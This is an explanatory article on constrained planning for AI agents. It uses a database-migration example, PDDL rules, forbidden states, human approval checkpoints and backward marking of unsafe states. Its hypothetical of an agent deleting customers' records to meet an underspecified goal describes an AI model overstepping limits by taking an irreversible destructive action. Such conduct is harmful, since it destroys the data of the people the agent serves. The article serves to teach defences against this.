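# Constrained planning for AI agents: forbidden states and human checkpoints

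## What constrained planning is

Constrained planning is the problem of finding the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal without breaking a given set of rules. It is part of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work out what to do before acting. Textbook examples involve delivery robots and container ports. The same methods apply to newer systems called language-model agents, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, or changing a database. Such an agent can do something within a minute that nobody can undo. The people who deploy it may therefore want it to avoid certain situations altogether and to stop and ask a person before taking certain steps, as well as finish the task.

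### States, actions and costs

A planning program, or planner, needs a model of the task. The basic unit of the model is the state, which describes the situation at one moment. *State Spaces*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, requires a state to contain everything the planner needs to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether the agent has reached its goal. This is often more than the agent's location. In one of the book's examples, a video-game character crosses a grid, burns a unit of fuel at each step and has to collect four coins. The state has to include the character's position, which coins it has collected and how much fuel it has left, because it can't move without fuel. Many other details can be left out. For a robot that delivers parcels, the book omits the battery level and the colour of the floor,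 and it notes that omitting a detail amounts to treating it as irrelevant.

An action takes the agent from one state to another and has a cost. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) let the cost stand for money, time or any other quantity worth keeping small, provided that it is never negative. A task graph shows each state as a dot, called a node, and each action as an arrow between two nodes, called an edge, with the cost written on it. Task graphs grow quickly. Ghallab and colleagues remark that even their toy harbour, with two robots and three containers, can have hundreds or thousands of states.

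A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, where each action is possible in the state that the one before it produced. If the actions are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, the cost of the plan is the sum

cost(a₁) + cost(a₂) + … + cost(aₙ),

and a plan is optimal if no other plan that reaches the goal has a smaller sum.

This makes planning the same mathematical problem as finding a route on a map. *Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of Poole and Mackworth's book, compares planning to the route planner on a phone, where the "best" route can be the one with the least distance, the least time, or the lowest total after weighing time, tolls, fuel and scenery. Graph theory calls the route with the lowest total the "shortest path" whatever the numbers measure, so the shortest path may contain more actions than other routes.

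This search happens inside the planner. The planner can follow an arrow that represents deleting a database, add up the costs of the steps after it and compare the total with the alternatives, all without deleting anything. A plan affects the world only when an agent starts to carry it out.

### A database migration

Suppose that a company asks an agent to migrate a live database, one that customers are using at that moment, to a new format. A very coarse model of the task has seven states:

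- S: the start, with the live data in the old format.
- B: the agent has taken a backup.
- H1: a person has approved the migration before it happens.
- M: the live data is in the new format.
- H2: a person has inspected the migrated data and signed off on it.
- X: the agent has dropped (deleted) the live data, and no backup exists.
- G: done, with the application running on the new format.

Ten actions connect them. The costs are in minutes.

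| Edge | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| S–X | The agent drops the live data | 1 |
| X–G | The agent creates empty tables in the new format and closes the task | 2 |
| S–M | The agent migrates the data | 4 |
| M–G | The agent runs its own final checks and closes the task | 2 |
| S–B | The agent takes a backup | 3 |
| B–M | The agent migrates the data | 4 |
| B–H1 | The agent asks for approval, and a person gives it | 5 |
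| H1–M | The agent migrates the data | 4 |
| M–H2 | The agent asks for sign-off, and a person gives it | 5 |
| H2–G | The agent closes the task | 1 |

The fastest plan is S–X–G, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 minutes. The agent deletes the customers' records, sets up empty tables and reports success.

An agent that is working correctly can drop the data, because the goal as the company wrote it asks only for an application that runs on the new format, and an application with no records meets that goal. Dropping the data is also much faster than converting it. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), a planning paper, describes a similar problem, in which a software agent frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

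Adding to the goal that all the old records must still exist at the end would prevent this particular disaster. But such a goal describes only the plan's last state. The company also cares about what happens along the way, such as whether anyone agreed to the migration before it started, so it needs rules that apply to the whole plan.

### States to avoid and approvals to obtain

*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) introduced a standard notation for rules over whole paths. It extended PDDL, the usual language for describing planning problems to a program, so that a condition could apply to the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. Earlier versions tested the goal only in the final state. The intended uses included safety conditions, legal constraints and operating procedures. Such rules exclude things that the agent could otherwise do. The agent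 in the example is able to drop the live data, so the edge S–X belongs in the graph even though a rule forbids it.

Two forms of rule matter most for agents. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the states that a plan passes through, in order. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, give these definitions, here in words:

- Always(φ): the condition φ is true in every one of the states s₀ to sₙ.
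- SometimeBefore(φ, ψ): if φ is true in some state sᵢ, then ψ was true in some earlier state sⱼ, with j < i.

A rule that forbids a state has the Always form. "Never enter X" means that "this state is not X" is true at every step. A rule that requires approval has the SometimeBefore form. For example, if the live data is in the new format in some state, a person must have approved the migration in an earlier state. The paper's examples use blocks on a table. One rule might keep a certain block off the table permanently, and another might let the agent stack that block on a second one only after putting a third block on the table. A plan is valid if every action is possible when the agent takes it, the last state meets the goal, and the whole sequence of states satisfies every rule. The constrained planner searches for the lowest-cost valid plan.

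A program can check that a plan avoids X by looking at the states one at a time. An approval rule depends on what happened earlier. In the example, the agent reaches the same node M whether it comes directly from S, through a backup, or through a backup and an approval, so checking the rule requires a record of the earlier steps.

An approval also differs from a block on a table because the agent can't produce it alone. It has to ask someone and wait. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. The researchers modelled handing a decision to a person as an action with its own disadvantages, since it takes up the person's time and the person may not answer. Some users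 wanted to be certain that particular decisions would come to them, whatever the system calculated was best, so the researchers let users set constraints that forbade or required an action. In the migration graph, asking takes five minutes on each of the edges B–H1 and M–H2, under the generous assumption that the person always answers and always says yes.

A hard constraint rules out every plan that breaks it, however good the plan is otherwise. If the rule is enforced with a penalty instead, a plan that breaks it gets a lower score, but the planner can still choose that plan if its other benefits are large enough.

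### The migration with X forbidden

If we add a hard constraint to the example that the agent must never enter X, the planner can delete node X and its two edges from the graph, then look for the lowest-weight route in what is left.

Every remaining route passes through M, so the problem splits into two parts, S to M and M to G. The fastest way from S to M is the direct edge, which takes 4 minutes, because any detour through B takes at least 3 + 4 = 7. From M to G, the direct edge takes 2 minutes, while going through H2 takes 5 + 1 = 6. The fastest permitted plan is therefore S–M–G, which takes 6 minutes.

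This is a better plan than the last one, since the records survive if the migration works. The agent still takes no backup, though, and it asks nobody. Both would take time, nothing in the graph gives them any value, and the only rule so far is about X. If the migration corrupts the data halfway through, the company has nothing to go back to. (The graph has no node for a failed migration, so the planner can't take that risk into account.)

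The rule made the task 3 minutes longer. A hard constraint can never improve the best plan, because it removes plans and adds none. The best remaining plan may be as good as before or worse, sometimes much worse, or there may be no plan left. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can plan under rules, describes a task in which an agent has to reach a red ball in a small grid of rooms. With no rules, the best plan takes 4 actions. The benchmark then adds three rules: a green door must stay locked throughout, the agent must visit a certain room at some point, and a purple box must be in another room at that moment or later. With these rules, the best plan takes 14 actions.

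### What the planner guarantees

Anyone can check the 6-minute answer by eye, but a graph of realistic size needs a program to do the search. An alternative is to ask a language model for a plan. *LexiCon* tested nine models this way, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and found that performance fell as the number of rules went up. On the red-ball task, o3's plan had the agent pick up a box that it wasn't facing, and a plan from DeepSeek's R1 broke the rule about the box. These models are from 2025, and later ones may do better. But even a much better model would only propose a plan, and something else would have to check that the plan obeys the rules and is the best one that does. A planner that searches for an optimal plan ensures both as part of the search.

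Such a planner guarantees only that it returns the lowest-cost plan that obeys the stated rules in the stated graph. Whether that plan works in practice depends on three conditions. First, the states, actions and costs in the graph must match the real task. Ghallab and colleagues list the assumptions of the simplest planning models, including that the world changes only when the agent acts, that actions have certain outcomes and that the agent always knows the current state. They concede that few if any real environments satisfy the whole list. Second, the rules must express what their author meant. The rule "never enter X" was presumably meant to protect the data, but S–M–G obeys it and leaves the data with no backup. Third, the agent must follow the plan. *Searching for Solutions* observes that a driver with a perfect route on the screen can still take a wrong turn or come to a closed road.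 The simplest procedure that Ghallab and colleagues give for carrying out a plan checks the actual state before each action and stops if the next action is impossible there, but it does not check whether that action is permitted.

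## Turning a task into a graph of states and actions

The migration graph has seven states, so a person can draw it node by node. Real tasks have far too many states to draw, so the person modeling the task lists facts and actions instead, and the planner works out the states from them.

### Facts, actions and the states they generate

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, a benchmark for turning plain text into planning problems, use the standard definition. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set is false. An action a comes with three sets of facts: pre(a), its preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it; add(a), which it makes true; and del(a), which it makes false. If the agent takes a in state s, the next state is

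(s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

To apply an action, the planner removes the facts the action makes false, adds the facts it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged.

If we leave the two approvals aside, four facts are enough for the migration:

- old-data-live: the customers' records are in the live database, in the old format.
- new-data-live: the customers' records are in the live database, in the new format.
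- backup-exists: there is a backup of the records.
- app-on-new-format: the application is running on the new format.

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take-backup | old-data-live | backup-exists | – | 3 |
| migrate | old-data-live | new-data-live | old-data-live | 4 |
| drop-live-data | old-data-live | – | old-data-live | 1 |
| close-task | new-data-live | app-on-new-format | – | 2 |
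| create-empty-tables | no live data in either format | app-on-new-format | – | 2 |

(The last action needs two facts to be false. The basic definition has no place for that, but most planners accept it.)

In the start state S, only old-data-live is true, and the goal is to make app-on-new-format true. The planner applies every action whose preconditions hold in S, then repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. Four facts allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the planner reaches ten of them. For example, it never reaches a state with live data in both formats, because no action leads there.

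The earlier graph covered this part of the task with five nodes: S, B, M, X and G. In the generated graph, M becomes two states, one with a backup and one without. G becomes four, because the application can be running with or without the records, and with or without a backup. The earlier graph used the same node for a successful migration and for an empty database. It also left out a state, Y, in which the agent has dropped the live data but a backup exists.

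Different sequences of actions often lead to the same state, so a planner can avoid a lot of repeated work by storing each state only once. *GATS* (Williams and Nowicki, 2026) describes a planner for language-model agents that does this and reuses what it has already worked out from each state, however the agent got there. For example, an agent can back up ten databases in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders, but those orders pass through only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

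### One action in PDDL

In PDDL, short for Planning Domain Definition Language, the action migrate looks like this:

```
(:action migrate
  :parameters (?d - database)
  :precondition (old-data-live ?d)
  :effect (and (not (old-data-live ?d))
               (new-data-live ?d)
               (increase (total-cost) 4)))
```

The first line names the action. The second shows that the action applies to a database. ?d stands for whichever database the planner is considering, so one description covers every database the company has. The third line gives the precondition, which is that the database's live data must be in the old format. The effect begins on the fourth line, where "not" marks a fact that becomes false, and the fifth line gives the fact that becomes true. The last line adds four minutes to the plan's total time.

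The action has no line about backup-exists. A fact that an action's effects leave out keeps its old value, so in the planner's model, any backup that existed before the migration still exists after it. If the migration script overwrote the backup to save disk space, the planner could not detect this.

PDDL splits a task into two files. The domain file holds what stays the same across tasks, mainly the actions. The problem file gives one task's objects (here, one database), the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. The goal lists only the facts that must be true at the end, so four different states can all count as G.

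### How much detail to include

Each added yes/no fact doubles the number of possible combinations, a growth known as state explosion. If the migration involves ten databases, the first three facts must be recorded for each one, and those thirty facts give 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A database's live data is never in both formats at once, so each database can be in only six of its eight combinations, but that still leaves 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A planner can often find a route by generating only a small part of the graph, but the growth is still a good reason to leave out facts that make no difference.

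It is less obvious which facts those are. Poole and Mackworth required a state to contain whatever the planner needs to predict the effects of actions and to recognise the goal. By that test, the state could omit backup-exists, because no action in the table has it as a precondition and the goal doesn't mention it.

If the state doesn't record whether a backup exists, taking a backup doesn't change the state, so B becomes the same state as S. X and Y also become the same state, one in which the live data is gone. The company can then no longer express the rule it wants, "never drop data that has no backup". Forbidding the merged state would ban dropping data even when a good backup exists, and permitting it would allow the loss of every record.

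A model for constrained planning must include every fact that a rule mentions, even facts that don't affect whether the agent can finish the task. This makes it risky to choose the facts before writing the rules.

A finer model can also include plans that a coarser one omits. From Y, the agent can create empty tables and close the task. Backing up, dropping the data and creating empty tables takes 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 minutes, the same as S–M–G, and the plan never enters X. The customers get an empty application, and their records remain in a backup that nobody has restored. The seven-state graph omits this plan because it has no edge for dropping the data after a backup, so it is a fair model of the task only if the agent never does that.

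### Graphs of subtasks

Engineers often use an agent's "task graph" to mean a different kind of graph, in which the nodes are jobs and an arrow from one job to another means the first must finish before the second can start. For the migration, it might run from "take backup" to "get approval" to "migrate" to "get sign-off" to "close the task".

Such a graph is compact. Ten independent jobs need ten nodes, while a graph of states needs 1,024, one for each set of jobs the agent could have finished so far. The smaller graph also shows which jobs can run in parallel and, if each job is labeled with its duration, the minimum time the whole task can take.

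It is this compact because it assumes that a finished job stays finished. Once the agent has marked "take backup" as done, the graph cannot record that somebody later deleted the backup. Its nodes also represent only jobs, not conditions of the world such as "the live data is gone and no backup exists", so a rule forbidding that condition has no node to refer to. A rule about order, such as requiring approval before migration, is easy to express.

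Software for building agents commonly uses a third sort of graph, the workflow graph. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safety rules, describes workflow graphs in which the nodes are agents, tools and control structures, and the edges show how data and control pass between them. Unlike a simple subtask graph, a workflow graph can have branches and loops, and a program can check its structure before anything runs. One such program, AgentProof, found structural defects in 27% of the 18 workflows its developers tried it on, and it takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. But a workflow graph describes the agent's software, and whether a backup exists at a given node depends on what has happened in the database, so the same node can be safe on one run and disastrous on another. Dantas and colleagues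 also point out that these checks need a graph fixed in advance, while most deployed agents plan as they go.

### Getting a language model to write it

Writing PDDL takes skill and time, and most people would rather describe the task in English and have a language model translate it. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the weak point of the approach. They cite one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct, meaning that they described the same task as the text.

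The benchmark, Planetarium, first appeared in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, working without examples, got the lower score, and Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model that Zuo and colleagues trained further on the benchmark's data, got the higher one. The tasks come from three standard puzzles, which involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles. To mark an answer, a program turns the starting facts and the goal into a graph, adds any facts the goal implies but doesn't state, and checks whether renaming the objects would make the result identical to the reference answer.

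The test covered only part of the translation into PDDL. The language models received a correct domain file and had to write only the problem file. Dantas and colleagues cite the result to support a warning about PDDL models with wrong preconditions and effects. The warning is sound, but in this test the domain file already supplied the correct preconditions and effects. Many of the errors were also fairly formal. The language models kept adding type labels that the domain file didn't use, probably because they had seen other versions of the same puzzles in training. Scores rose considerably when the marking program ignored these labels.

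The numbers are also out of date for the best models. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems, again supplying the domain file. Each model could revise its answer up to twice after automatic feedback.

| Language model | Year of test | Correct, no example given | Correct, one example given |
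|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 24.8% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2026 | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 100% | 100% |

The revisions explain little of the improvement, since the two strongest models' first attempts were already 93% to 98% correct. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the benchmark, which had been public for two years. Still, a company that uses a strong model for this job shouldn't plan around the 24.8% figure, though one that uses a small, cheap model probably should. Translating goals alone seems to be easier. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), six models translated video-game testers' informal goals. All six got more than 92% right, and the best reached 96%.

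Results are weaker on problems that involve quantities and durations. On 60 such problems, the files that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote passed the automatic checks at least 93% of the time, but no more than 25% matched the reference. The comparison is strict, and Rosa and colleagues caution that a file can differ from the reference and still be correct. But typical faults included missing starting values and a missing or wrong statement of what the planner should minimise, and either can change which plan is optimal.

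The migration also needs the harder half of the translation, because nobody has written down its actions yet. Researchers usually measure success at this by whether the resulting plan works. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a short description of a setting, the names of the actions and the problem, and had it write both files using tools to check the syntax and run a planner. They then ran each plan in a simulator. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, 95 of 106 attempts (89.6%) produced a working plan, compared with at most 45.3% for the earlier translation methods they tested. In two of the eleven failures, the planner got no plan from the files. In the other nine, the planner accepted a plan that failed in the simulator.

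The setting with coloured rings on pegs shows how such failures arise. The description states that a robot arm can pick up a ring from a peg, but omits that it can't pull one out from under another, which any human reader would assume. Language models often left this condition out of the preconditions, so the planner produced plans that moved buried rings. Laule and colleagues dealt with this by having a second language model, which didn't see the PDDL, check the plan against the original description. When they removed this reviewer, success on the ring problems fell from 93.3% to 40%.

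Translation isn't always needed to get a working plan. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four test sets with PDDL and did much worse without it, but Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way. Even for a model like that, PDDL adds a written account of the task that people can inspect and attach rules to.

### A valid plan for the wrong task

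Of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote for Planetarium, 96.1% parsed as grammatical PDDL and 94.4% led to a plan, but only 24.8% were correct. Most of the files that produced a plan therefore described a different task. Newer models make this mistake less often, but checking that a file parses and produces a plan still wouldn't detect it.

In the migration, a single extra fact can cause this. Suppose the company's instructions mention that "the database is backed up every night", so the language model lists backup-exists among the facts that are true at the start, but the nightly job has been failing for a month. The file still parses, and the planner looks for the fastest plan that never enters X. It finds one that takes three minutes. The plan drops the live data, which leads to Y because a backup supposedly exists, and then creates empty tables. A plan validator, which checks step by step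 that each action is possible and that the goal is true at the end, approves the plan because it uses the same incorrect file. The agent then deletes the only copy of the customers' records.

Textual similarity to a correct file is also a poor sign that a generated file works. *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark for generated domain files, separately scores textual similarity, whether the file is usable, and whether its preconditions and effects are correct. When *Agent2World* (2025) compared several methods on this benchmark, asking a language model directly for the file produced the text closest to the reference, with a similarity of 82.8 out of 100, but only 45.5% of the files were usable.

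Another language model can check the file against the description, as the reviewer in the ring problems did with the plan. Rosa and colleagues used such a critic and examined 24 of its verdicts by hand. It was right in 13 cases, which is close to chance, though the sample is small. It accepted three of the seven files that misdescribed the task and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

Running the plan is the best of these tests, but it covers only the part of the graph that the plan passes through. If drop-live-data has the wrong effects in the graph, a plan that migrates properly will still work, and the error will remain. This hardly matters for ordinary planning, but a constrained planner also depends on the edges it avoids, because it can keep the agent out of X only if the graph shows correctly which actions lead there.

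### Checking a finished graph

If the company has logs of earlier migrations, a program can replay them to test the model, checking at each step whether the model allows the action someone took and correctly predicts the state that followed. A mismatch points to a particular line in an action's definition. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) automates something similar by feeding example problems and their known plans back to the language model that writes the domain file.

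Logs are useful for finding preconditions that are too strict and effects that are wrong in ordinary use, but they provide little evidence about things that have never happened. If every past migration began with a backup, the logs can't show what happens without one. Rare outcomes can also be overlooked. When nobody has formally described an action, Williams and Nowicki's planner learns its effects from logs. It predicts the most frequent outcome, and its confidence depends only on how many times the action has been run, reaching the maximum after ten runs. An action that worked nine times and corrupted the data once would therefore go into the graph as one that works, with full confidence.

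The model also needs a check in the other direction, to confirm that known accidents, from the company's own history or anyone else's, can happen in it. The modeller writes each one as a condition on states and runs the planner with all rules switched off to find a plan that reaches it. For the migration, the condition is that there is no live data in either format and no backup. In the correct model, the planner immediately finds a one-step plan, drop-live-data. In the model with the imaginary nightly backup, it finds no plan, because backup-exists is true from the start and no action makes it false. If an accident has happened in reality but can't happen in the graph, a fact, an action or an effect is wrong or missing. This test takes little work and catches an error that parsing, planning and validation all miss.

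It only covers accidents that somebody can name, though, so people who know the systems should also read the actions one by one and ask what else each one changes. Even the ten-database migration, with about 60 million states, has only five actions to read, because each description covers every database. A database administrator who read the table above would probably object to take-backup. Customers keep placing orders while the database is live, so a backup starts to go out of date as soon as the agent has taken it, but in the model backup-exists stays true permanently. If the agent then waits an hour for approval, a restore would lose an hour of orders. The model needs another fact, such as whether the backup is recent, before any rule can take account of that. Experts can still overlook some facts.

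The starting facts need separate attention because they change with every task. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) built household agents that can only choose actions whose preconditions hold in a PDDL model. They prove that every resulting plan is possible in the model. They also state that for the plan to be possible in the agent's surroundings, the action model must be sound and the agent must have identified the objects around it correctly. Their agents succeeded in more than 90% of tasks, and the remaining failures came mostly from incorrect starting facts. A household agent has to get these facts from camera images. This step is easier for a database agent, because a program can query the backup system and set backup-exists from the result instead of relying on what the instructions say about nightly backups.

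## Defining the forbidden states

The migration has had only one rule so far, "never enter X", where X was a disaster that somebody had already imagined. Companies usually begin with a vaguer rule, such as "don't do any damage". Weld and Etzioni tried to turn instructions like this into rules that a planner can check. They started from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which a robot must protect people from harm before it obeys orders, and asked how to define "harm" for a program.

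Weld and Etzioni considered three more ambitious ways to keep an agent from causing harm before settling for two simple kinds of rule. The first was to give the agent a score for every state of the world, but it might then have to compare every possible plan to find the best one. The second was to require a proof, in a general logic of time, that each action is harmless, but finding such proofs takes far too much computation. The third was to build caution into the agent's reactions by hand, but engineers would have to redo that work for each new goal and for each user with a different idea of harm. The simple rules can express less, but an ordinary planner can enforce them.

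### Protecting and restoring

The stricter rule is dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition on the state. If s₀ is the starting state and s₁, …, sₙ are the states after each action, a plan satisfies the rule when

if C is true in s₀, then C is true in all of s₁, …, sₙ.

A condition can contain a variable, and the rule then applies to each object separately. In slightly simplified notation, one of the paper's examples is

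dont-disturb(on-tape(f) or exists(f)).

For every file f, either a copy must be on tape or the file itself must exist. The agent may delete a file that has a copy on tape, but not one that has none. The migration needs a rule of the same shape:

dont-disturb(backup-exists(d) or old-data-live(d) or new-data-live(d)).

For every database d, the records must always exist somewhere. This rule is another way to say "never enter X", using the facts that make up the planner's states.

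The weaker rule, restore(C), allows C to become false along the way, but if C was true at the start, it must be true again at the end. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards.

Weld and Etzioni rank a dont-disturb rule above the user's order and a restore rule below it. If the agent can free disk space only by deleting files that have no copy, the dont-disturb rule means it should refuse. But it should break the restore rule and leave one file uncompressed if that is the only way to do the job.

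The migration needs both dont-disturb and restore rules. The dont-disturb rule above still permits the plan from the previous section that leaves customers with empty tables and their records in a backup. The rule restore(old-data-live(d) or new-data-live(d)) addresses this by requiring live records at the end. But this rule ranks below the order, so an agent that can't get the migration to work may still deliver the empty application. A company that would object to this should make live records part of the goal.

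Weld and Etzioni's method for restore rules can also miss a good plan. The planner first finds a way to reach the goal, ignoring tidiness, and then tries to add actions that clean up. If a particular cleanup is impossible, it skips it. Suppose it first picks the plan with the empty tables. The model has no action for restoring a backup, so the cleanup fails, and the planner never goes back to try migrating the data, which would have left nothing to clean up. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this flaw but found that it didn't matter in the cases they tried, because most actions in software and in kitchens are easy to reverse, unlike dropping a database. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) avoids the two phases by minimising the sum of the action costs and a penalty for changed facts.

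### Why only new violations count

A dont-disturb rule works like an Always rule in PDDL3, except that it protects a condition only if the condition was true at the start. Suppose a company wants all of a manager's files to be unreadable to others, but one is already readable. An Always rule would be broken before the agent did anything, so no plan could satisfy it, whereas a dont-disturb rule would only stop the agent from making more of the files readable.

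Because of this difference, any set of dont-disturb rules is consistent. An agent that does nothing disturbs nothing, so the empty plan satisfies all the rules. Suppose one department protects "the data is in the old format" and another protects "the data is not in the old format". These would contradict each other as Always rules, but as dont-disturb rules they only forbid changing the format, which may be unwise but is possible to obey. Guaranteed consistency is valuable because consistency can be very hard to check. For Always rules in full first-order logic, no program can decide in every case whether a set of rules contradicts itself.

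This doesn't mean that the rules are compatible with the goal. The empty plan obeys everything and migrates nothing.

Counting only new violations also fails to protect conditions that become true after the start. For example, dont-disturb(backup-exists) would let the agent make a backup and then delete it, because no backup existed at the start. The longer rule for the migration doesn't have this problem, because the data is live at the start, which makes the whole "or" condition true.

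### The test on each action

The planner enforces a dont-disturb rule while it builds the plan. Whenever it considers adding an action, it compares each effect of the action with each rule and works out under what circumstances the effect would break the rule. If the rule protects "P or Q" and the effect makes P false, the answer is "if Q is false". If there are no such circumstances, the planner adds the action. Otherwise it has four options, which Weld and Etzioni call repairs:

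- Disavow: if the effect was already true in the starting state, the action does no new damage, and the planner can add it.
- Confront: if the action has the effect only under some condition, the planner adds the action and commits to making that condition false beforehand.
- Evade: the planner makes sure that the circumstances that would break the rule don't hold after the action, usually by adding another action first.
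- Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to the goal.

In the paper's example, the agent has to bring disk use below 90% and considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Deletion would remove the file, which breaks the rule if there is no copy on tape. The planner can't disavow this effect, because the file exists at the start, and can't confront it, because deletion always removes the file. It can either copy the file to tape first, which is an evasion, or refuse to delete it.

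Similarly, the planner must either take a backup before dropping the live data in the migration or leave that action out. Migrating the data also makes old-data-live false, so the test flags it too, but evasion needs no extra step because the same action makes new-data-live true. Confrontation would work if, for example, the migration script overwrote the backup only when the disk was nearly full. The planner could then keep the script and free some disk space before running it.

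Each test is fast, and its running time grows with the number of effects times the length of the rule. The impact on the whole search is harder to predict, because refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine but may also force the planner to search much further for one that works.

### What the rules assume

The guarantee holds only if the agent has complete and correct information, nothing but the agent changes the world, and every action has predictable effects. The simplest planning models make the same assumptions. All three can fail in the migration, because the backup listed in the starting facts may not exist, a colleague may delete it if it does, and the conversion may corrupt the data.

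In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) regard incomplete models as inevitable for systems that work outside controlled settings. Weld and Etzioni leave the question open. They consider extending the rules to other people's actions, so that the agent would also stop a colleague from deleting the backup. They expect users would find such an agent extremely annoying, and that it might spend its time looking for dangers instead of working.

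Even under ideal assumptions, the rules protect only what somebody has listed. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) try to avoid harm that nobody has listed. Their simplest method prefers the plan that changes the fewest facts beyond those specified in the goal. This treats a moved chair and a broken vase alike. A better method identifies what other people or agents could have achieved before the plan but can't achieve afterwards. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oily squares. The direct route blocks three goals that the animals might have, such as a beaver reaching a tree. A route on which the truck cleans up some of the oil blocks only one.

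This would flag the three-minute migration plan without any rule about data loss, because a support worker who could look up an order yesterday can't today. But somebody still has to list the goals other people might have. That list may be easier to write than a list of disasters, but people can still leave things off it.

### Forbidden states, actions and sequences

"Never enter X" forbids a state. Companies also want to forbid actions and sequences, and the differences affect what a rule catches.

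Forbidding a state rules out every sequence of actions that leads to it. For example, a rule that the live data and the backup must never both be missing applies whether the agent would cause this by dropping the tables, overwriting them or deleting the backup after a failed conversion. The weakness is that the planner has to predict correctly which actions lead to the forbidden state.

A forbidden action, such as "never run drop-live-data on a customer database", needs no prediction. A program can recognise the command and block it, even if the model of its effects is wrong. But the rule covers only the commands it names, and an agent can empty a table in other ways. It also blocks harmless uses, such as dropping old data after a good migration. (The alternative is to list the permitted actions and block all others.)

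The steps in a forbidden sequence may each be acceptable alone. For example, migrating data and asking for approval are both acceptable, but migrating the data before asking for approval is forbidden.

*SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark of household tasks for robots that language models control, uses a similar division:

| SafeMind's term | What it requires | Household example | Migration example |
|---|---|---|---|
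| Factual | A condition holds at every step | No hand inside while the blade spins | The records always survive somewhere |
| Causal | One action comes before another | Release the pressure before opening the cooker | Get approval before migrating |
| Temporal | An action falls within a time window | Turn off the stove within two steps | Start converting within ten minutes of the backup |

The temporal type deals with a problem from the previous section, the backup that goes out of date while the agent waits. *SafeMind* has no separate type for forbidden actions and counts "always refuse to do A" as a factual rule.

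All the agents that *SafeMind* tested followed temporal rules least often, probably because they miscounted steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without any added agent software, broke no rules in 89.7% of the tasks whose instructions stated the rules, but in only 10.3% of the tasks where the instruction itself was dangerous and the model had to notice this. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much a written rule helps, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, the gap is a good reason to write the rules down instead of relying on the agent to work out what would be harmful.

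The planner can treat all three types as forbidden states if the state contains enough facts. To forbid an action, the modeller adds a fact that the action makes true and forbids every state with that fact. To forbid migrating without approval, the modeller records approval in the state and forbids any state where the new data is live but approval has not been given. A time limit requires a clock or a step counter in the state, which makes the graph larger.

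### States from which disaster may be unavoidable

A list of forbidden states is rarely complete, even when it names every disaster. An agent can be in a state where nothing bad has happened yet but where it can no longer be sure of avoiding one. A planner can find these states by working backwards from the list:

1. Mark every forbidden state.
2. Look at each unmarked state. If every action available there may lead to a marked state, mark it too.
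3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The marked states are the unsafe ones. In any other state, the agent has at least one action that can't lead to a marked state.

To see this in the migration, split the conversion into two steps. The agent first locks the tables, and then it converts them. While the tables are locked, the backup software can't read them, and the database releases the lock only after the conversion. The conversion usually works but sometimes destroys the data. Five states are enough:

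- S: the records are live and there is no backup.
- B: a backup exists. (This stands for everything that can happen after a backup, since no action in the model deletes one.)
- L: the tables are locked, the records are intact, and there is no backup.
- M: the records are live in the new format, without a backup.
- X: the records are gone.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| S | Take a backup | B |
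| S | Lock the tables | L |
| S | Drop the live data | X |
| L | Convert the data | M or X |

In B and M, the agent can also stay where it is.

The planner begins by marking X. On the first pass, it marks L, because the only action there may lead to X. It doesn't mark S, because two of the three actions there lead to unmarked states. On the second pass, locking the tables in S also counts as dangerous, because L is now marked. Dropping the data was already dangerous, but taking a backup still leads to an unmarked state, so S stays unmarked. The second pass marks no new states, so the planner stops. The unsafe states are L and X, and the only permitted action in S is to take a backup.

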